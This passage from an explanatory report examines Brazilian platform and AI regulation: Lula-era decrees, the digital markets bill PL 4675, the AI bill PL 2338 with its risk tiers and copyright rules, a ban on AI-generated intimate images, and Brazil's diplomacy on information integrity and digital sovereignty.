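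Critics also have a serious argument that the decrees exceed the president's powers, because the Marco Civil as Congress wrote it contains no duty of care. João Archegas raised a similar objection to the ministry's ordinance in 2023. The government has a better answer now, because the duty comes from the STF's binding interpretation of the Marco Civil. The two-hour rule also has a basis in the statute's original exception for intimate images.

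Other provisions have a weaker legal basis. It is hard to find a law that requires platforms to reduce the reach of coordinated attacks. Penalties may also be open to challenge, because the fines in the Marco Civil are for breaking its rules on personal data and records, and a decree cannot create new punishments. A company fined by the ANPD for a systemic failure could argue that Congress never authorised the fine. If a court agreed, victims could still sue the platform under the STF ruling, but the regulator would lose much of its power.

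The other worry is that the ANPD is too weak or will become too weak. Costa (2026), in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, reported in September that after a new initiative by the Ministry of Justice, technology companies feared the ANPD would lose influence as parts of the government competed to write the rules. Companies have their own reasons to prefer one technical regulator to several political ones, but their concern is reasonable. The ban on ordering removals applies only to the ANPD, so it would protect users less if a ministry took over the work.

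### After the 2026 election

Lula won a fourth term at the end of October 2026. In his victory speech, he complained of foreign interference in the election through digital platforms and promised to press ahead with regulation, according to Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026).

The first result was a competition bill for digital markets, PL 4675. The government submitted it in September 2025, and the Chamber passed it on 3 December by 311 votes to 160, with two abstentions. It creates a digital markets unit within Cade, Brazil's competition authority. Cade could designate a group as systemically relevant if its annual revenue exceeds 50 billion reais worldwide or 5 billion in Brazil and it meets six tests of market power, such as control of important data and other businesses' dependence on it. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft could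 all qualify.

Abrão (2026) explains in *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs* that designation would not impose any duties automatically. Cade would choose them in a separate case for each company. It could, for example, make a phone maker allow apps from outside its own store or stop a search engine from favouring its owner's services. The Finance Ministry estimates that the bill could save Brazilian businesses that sell through the big platforms up to 50.6 billion reais, according to Cavalcanti and Niederauer (2026) in *Projeto das big techs segue ao Senado e será debatido em audiência*. The government wrote the bill, so its estimate deserves some caution.

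The bill takes up the market-power half of Brant's 2022 argument, which had received much less attention after the riots. SECOM drafted it with the ministries of Finance and Justice, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, though that does not show how much of it came from Brant. He had also wanted competition rules that explicitly protected democratic debate. Martins (2026) notes in *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs* that the bill does not deal with content moderation.

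Opponents still called the bill censorship. Nikolas Ferreira, a deputy from Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL), celebrated in November when the Chamber postponed the vote again, describing the bill as state interference in platforms (Leitão, 2026, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*). This time the accusation did not stop the bill. It probably helped that the regulator already existed and that the duties concern app stores and search rankings, which are hard to present as censorship of Bible verses.

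The Senate still has to vote, and its membership will change when the new Congress sits in February 2027. The Liberal Party won the most Senate seats in October. Dias (2026), in *O Congresso brasileiro foi tomado pela extrema direita*, names three newly elected senators, Gustavo Gayer, Bia Kicis and Marcel van Hattem, who as deputies proposed loosening the ECA Digital and overturning the May decrees. Dias writes for a group that campaigns against the technology companies, but *Bancada digital no Congresso, ampliada na eleição, pretende reverter boa parte* (2026), in the less partisan Jornal de Brasília, also reports that the enlarged digital bloc wants to reverse much of the regulation.

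The oversight system that Brant spent three years arguing for rests largely on the decrees, which are the easiest part for his opponents to remove. Congress can suspend, by a simple majority in each house, a decree that goes beyond the president's powers, and the president cannot veto the decision. Opponents would need a new law to weaken the ECA Digital, and Lula could veto it, although Congress can override him. They could also replace the STF's rules on liability with a law of their own, since the court invited Congress to legislate, but the judges could strike down a law that simply restored the old Article 19.

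They may not want to remove all of it. Jornal de Brasília adds that the bloc could revive a different kind of regulation, aimed at what the bloc sees as platforms' bias against conservatives. Bolsonaro tried something similar in September 2021 with a provisional measure that restricted platforms' freedom to delete posts, but the president of the Senate sent it back. Brant's critics have warned since 2023 that a later government could use the new powers for its own ends, and such regulation would be a plausible example.

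Brant was still Secretary of Digital Policy when Bitencourt interviewed him in September 2026, but he has no fixed term, and Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (2026), the president was considering in late November a ministry for digital government that would unite technology policy and include Serpro and Dataprev, the state's data-processing companies. Moving platform policy there would take it out of the president's communication office, which would resolve one of the oldest objections to Brant's role.

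## What has Brant sought on AI and in international forums?

Brant comes to AI through his work on platforms. His article with Santos defending the May 2026 decrees mentions AI in a passage about violence against women. One decree forbids AI systems to generate intimate images of third parties. Santos and Brant call this ban a forward-looking answer to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI. The article describes harm to identifiable people today and does not discuss the dangers that some researchers see in advanced AI itself, such as systems that escape human control.

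Pita, speaking as a director in Brant's secretariat, set out a SECOM view of Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338, in the presentation *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*. She praised the Senate for hearing many groups and improving the text. She approved of rules that get stricter as the risk rises and of lighter treatment for small companies. She also warned that opaque systems put citizens at an enormous disadvantage.

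Like Brant's duty of care, the bill would require companies to look for risks before anyone is hurt. But the text Pita praised no longer contained the part closest to Brant's argument.

### What PL 2338 would do

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the AI bill in 2023, based on a draft by a commission of jurists, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. It sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It bans uses with "excessive risk", such as government scoring of citizens' social behaviour and autonomous weapons. "High-risk" uses, including many in hiring, education, health and policing, remain legal but are subject to legal obligations.

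Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so someone would have to assess the system's likely effects on people's rights and check it for discrimination. The chain would also need staff able to overrule it. An applicant ranked last could ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a person review it. Almost none of this would apply if the chain used similar software to predict how many mangoes to order.

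The bill would place extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, when the models' scale could cause widespread harm. These developers would have to test for foreseeable risks and reduce them. This part of the bill comes closest to concerns about advanced AI, though the bill is mostly about rights.

The ANPD would coordinate a network of regulators called the SIA, in which bodies that already supervise fields such as health or banking would keep their roles. In December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill to set up this network, as IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) describes. Under the constitution, only the president can propose a law that gives federal agencies new duties, and PL 2338 came from a senator. Without the second bill, a company could have asked the courts to strike down the regulator. PL 2630 had a similar weakness.

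### The missing recommendation systems

Since 2022 Brant has argued that the main problem with platforms is how they choose what people see. An earlier draft of PL 2338 would have treated recommendation systems as a high-risk use of AI, so social networks would have had to assess them much as an employer would assess its hiring software.

Opposition senators feared censorship, as the opponents of PL 2630 had. Brasil de Fato reported that the dispute centred on passages requiring AI systems to respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation. On 5 December 2024 the government and the opposition made a deal. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, removed some of these passages, and the Senate's AI committee approved the bill without a recorded vote.

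The Senate's final text leaves recommendation systems off the high-risk list and allows only a separate law to regulate how AI moderates or recommends content. Earlier that year, the Chamber had shelved PL 2630, the most obvious candidate for such a law.

The government accepted this trade, probably sensibly, because a fight over social media could easily have blocked rules on hiring and policing that had much wider support. But it meant the country's main AI bill would not cover the AI system that most Brazilians use every day. The STF ruling and the May decrees have since partly filled this gap, because a platform that keeps recommending seriously illegal content can now be liable for a systemic failure. They do not cover the lawful but inflammatory posts that Brant complained about in 2022.

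### Copyright and journalism

*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that PL 2338 would require AI developers to pay rights holders. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used in training, and authors could prohibit this use of their works. Research institutions, libraries and schools would get exceptions for non-commercial work.

This takes up a problem that PL 2370 left unsolved. A search engine that shows a headline sends some readers to the newspaper, but a chatbot that summarises the article may send none, so the newspaper loses the visit as well as any payment. At a debate held by Congress's advisory council on communication in August 2026, Silvana Bahia of the University of São Paulo said AI now mediates knowledge, a role that used to belong mainly to journalism, education and research, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA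 deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Pita, by then SECOM's deputy secretary, was on a panel there.

Sérgio Branco, who directs the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, told the council that transparency about training data is essential for trust. He also warned against demands that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. The payment rule carries that risk. A start-up in Campinas that trains a model on Brazilian newspapers would clearly owe money. A foreign company that did its copying abroad could argue that Brazilian copyright law doesn't apply, and a court might take years to decide. Until then, the rule would put the greatest burden on the companies the government says it wants to help.

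### Industry's objections and the long wait

Technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) lobbied against the bill in the Senate, arguing mainly that heavy rules would slow innovation in a country that already trails the leaders. A November 2024 commentary in Brasil de Fato blamed them and right-wing senators for blocking an earlier vote.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) called the idea that regulation kills innovation a fallacious prophecy and said the bill aims to promote responsible innovation. They are well informed but hardly neutral, since Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the commission that wrote the original draft. Clear rules can help a company that wants to sell to a cautious hospital or bank. But following them costs money, which Google can bear more easily than a firm with ten employees, so the lighter treatment that Pita praised matters.

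In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025. In its summary of the hearings, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) saw the beginnings of a Brazilian approach distinct from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. Bruno Bioni founded that organisation, so this is also a friendly reading.

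The bill then stalled, and the committee finished 2025 without voting on it, although Ribeiro had said it would (Correio Braziliense, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*, 2025). In June 2026 Ribeiro was still writing his report, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

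Motta's condition makes sense because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes. An agreement in advance would avoid a second long negotiation with a Senate that will have more members hostile to regulation from February.

### AI rules already in force

Brazil has meanwhile adopted AI rules for specific problems. In 2024, the electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required parties to label other AI-generated material. The ECA Digital should cover popular chatbots, and its implementing decree sets duties for them. Another rule, which Santos and Brant praised, bans using AI to generate intimate images.

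The ban applies before an image exists, whereas the decree's two-hour removal rule applies only after someone has made the image and others may have saved it. Early in 2026, users of X were getting Grok, the network's own chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures of real women. A removal rule would have dealt with those pictures one by one. Under the ban, a company that offers such a tool would be at fault for letting it produce them.

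The ban applies Brant's argument about systems to AI, and the argument is unusually strong in this case. A picture that falsely shows a woman naked has very little value as speech, and developers can test whether a model produces such pictures before they release it. But the rule can do little about someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer. Its legal basis may also be weak, because the decree rests on the Marco Civil, which Congress wrote about internet services and users' posts. The ban would be legally safer in PL 2338 or a short bill on deepfakes.

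### UNESCO, the G20 and the UN

Abroad, Brazil has mainly promoted information integrity, meaning an environment in which people can find accurate and reliable information. Brant's office does much of this work.

The first forum was UNESCO's conference on platforms in Paris in February 2023. In a letter to the conference, Lula defended both individual free expression and society's collective right to receive reliable information. Brant had said much the same in 2022, and Intervozes had been saying it for years, though that doesn't prove he drafted the letter.

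UNESCO published its guidelines for governing digital platforms that November, after receiving more than 10,000 comments. Under the guidelines, platforms should assess their effects on human rights and be open about how they moderate, and governments should keep regulators independent. The guidelines focus more on platforms' systems than on individual posts, so a country that followed them would have something like the duty of care. They are not binding, however, and Brazil could not fully meet them at the time because the Chamber had already rejected an independent regulator.

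Brazil had more control over the agenda in 2024, when it held the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. It made information integrity one of four priorities for the group's digital ministers, and Brant presented this agenda. The ministers included the subject in their declaration in Maceió in September, a first for the G20.

In their declaration at the Rio summit in November, the leaders said that new technologies such as AI had greatly increased the speed and reach of disinformation and hate speech. They stressed the need for platforms to be transparent and responsible "in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks", which meant that each country would go on applying its own law. That qualification probably allowed governments as different as those of France, China and Javier Milei's Argentina to agree, but it also left the statement on platforms with little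 force.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In its section on information integrity, they urged platforms to be more open about their systems and governments to cooperate against disinformation in line with international law. The compact also led to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern AI. Like the G20 declaration, it is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

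At the G7 summit in June 2026, Lula again called for platform regulation and for global AI governance that includes more countries, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). Bioni and colleagues count this diplomacy as part of Brazil's case for its own AI bill. This diplomacy would be more persuasive if the bill had passed.

Brant can still use these texts to answer critics in Brazil who describe platform duties as an eccentric project of the Lula government. The G20 and the UN have endorsed the general idea, though not any particular Brazilian rule.

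### The climate initiative

The most practical result of this work is the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched at the Rio summit. It funds research and journalism about climate disinformation and encourages governments to act on it. Chile, Denmark, France, Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom were the first other countries to support the initiative.

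The initiative aimed to raise $10 million to $15 million over three years for a fund that UNESCO manages. That is a small sum for a global problem, not much more than one maximum fine under the ECA Digital. Brazil contributed the first $1 million. UNESCO's 2025 call drew 447 proposals from nearly 100 countries, which suggests that demand far exceeds the money available.

Lula promised that COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, would be the "COP of truth". A dozen countries, including Brazil, endorsed a declaration on climate information there. They pledged to support reliable reporting and protect environmental journalists, and called on companies to be more transparent about advertising. The United States, where most of the large platforms are based, did not sign. The declaration is voluntary and was separate from the decisions that all the countries at the conference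 negotiated.

Climate is a good subject for this approach. Scientists agree on the main facts, so officials have less room to define truth to suit themselves than they would in a dispute about an election. Paying independent researchers also carries much less risk of censorship than ordering companies to act. But so far the fund has only made grants, and it will take several years to find out whether the research changes what platforms recommend.

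### Who decides what has integrity?

Many defenders of free speech worry about the phrase "information integrity" because, unlike terrorism and child abuse, it has no definition in criminal law to limit it, and a government could invoke it against almost any statement it considers unreliable. Digital rights groups raised a similar objection while UNESCO was drafting its guidelines, warning that authoritarian governments would quote the parts about harmful content and ignore those about independent regulators.

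Russia illustrates their concern. In 2022, it made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, yet its government could join the G20 consensus two years later because the text defers to each country's laws.

Critics can also find an example in SECOM. In May 2024, during the deadly floods in Rio Grande do Sul, Paulo Pimenta, then the minister in charge of SECOM, asked the Justice Ministry to have the authorities investigate posts about the rescue effort, some of them by opposition politicians. False rumours during a flood can send volunteers to the wrong place or discourage donations, but some of the posts were attacks on the government's competence. Officials had also dismissed reports of fines on trucks carrying donations, and the transport agency then acknowledged that it had fined a few of them. The request came from Pimenta, not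 Brant, but it is still uncomfortable for Brant's secretariat, which is part of SECOM and promotes information integrity.

Supporters reply that the term is meant to be broader and gentler than "fighting disinformation". It covers media education, local journalism and access to data, none of which involves deleting anything. The UN texts also tie it to human rights law, which allows restrictions on speech only if they are lawful and necessary. This fairly describes how Brazil has used the term abroad. In Brazil, it is safest to keep the term out of any rule that carries a penalty. The STF and the May decrees mostly do so, because their duty of care depends on a list of serious crimes rather than on whether a post is accurate.

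### Digital sovereignty and American pressure

By 2026 the government was talking more about digital sovereignty, a country's capacity to set rules for and control the digital systems it depends on. The US had given it a strong reason to do so. In a July 2025 letter, Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complained about Bolsonaro's prosecution and secret orders to censor American social media platforms. The US later exempted many products, but its trade investigation also covered electronic payments, where Brazil's central bank runs Pix, a free and very popular alternative to card companies.

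Brant spoke positively about the government's digital record in a September 2026 conversation with Bitencourt. He described how the government had resisted American demands and set out what he sees as the pillars of digital sovereignty. His claim that sovereignty goes well beyond regulation is partly a concession that regulation has limits, because a country has reason to hesitate before fining a company whose servers it needs. If a regulator penalises a foreign cloud provider that also hosts hospital records, for example, the provider has leverage that legislation cannot remove.

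In August 2026 the government was preparing measures to expand Brazil's capacity to develop and use AI, according to Brasil de Fato's *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial* (2026). *Lula defende soberania digital* (Abrão, 2026) reported that Lula told a meeting on the subject that Brazil was ready for the "AI era" but would not try to compete with China or the United States. That position is realistic, but it means Brazilians will mostly keep using models made elsewhere, so Brazil will still need rules such as PL 2338 for systems it doesn't control.

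Sovereignty is a less precise goal than preventing harm. It can justify a public data centre, a tax on foreign companies or a refusal to discuss criticism from abroad. Some American complaints deserve an answer whoever makes them. Secret removal orders, for example, are also a problem for Brazilian users, who cannot appeal against an order they don't know about.

The Chamber passed the digital markets bill despite growing American trade pressure, which Mann (2026) described in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* on 1 December, two days before the vote. American technology companies oppose the bill, which resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). Motta stressed after the vote that the bill expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free expression, as Câmara dos Deputados'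 *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* records. That assurance answers the charge of censorship but not the commercial objection. PL 2338 would give some of the same companies a further commercial objection, because it would make them pay for the works they train on.
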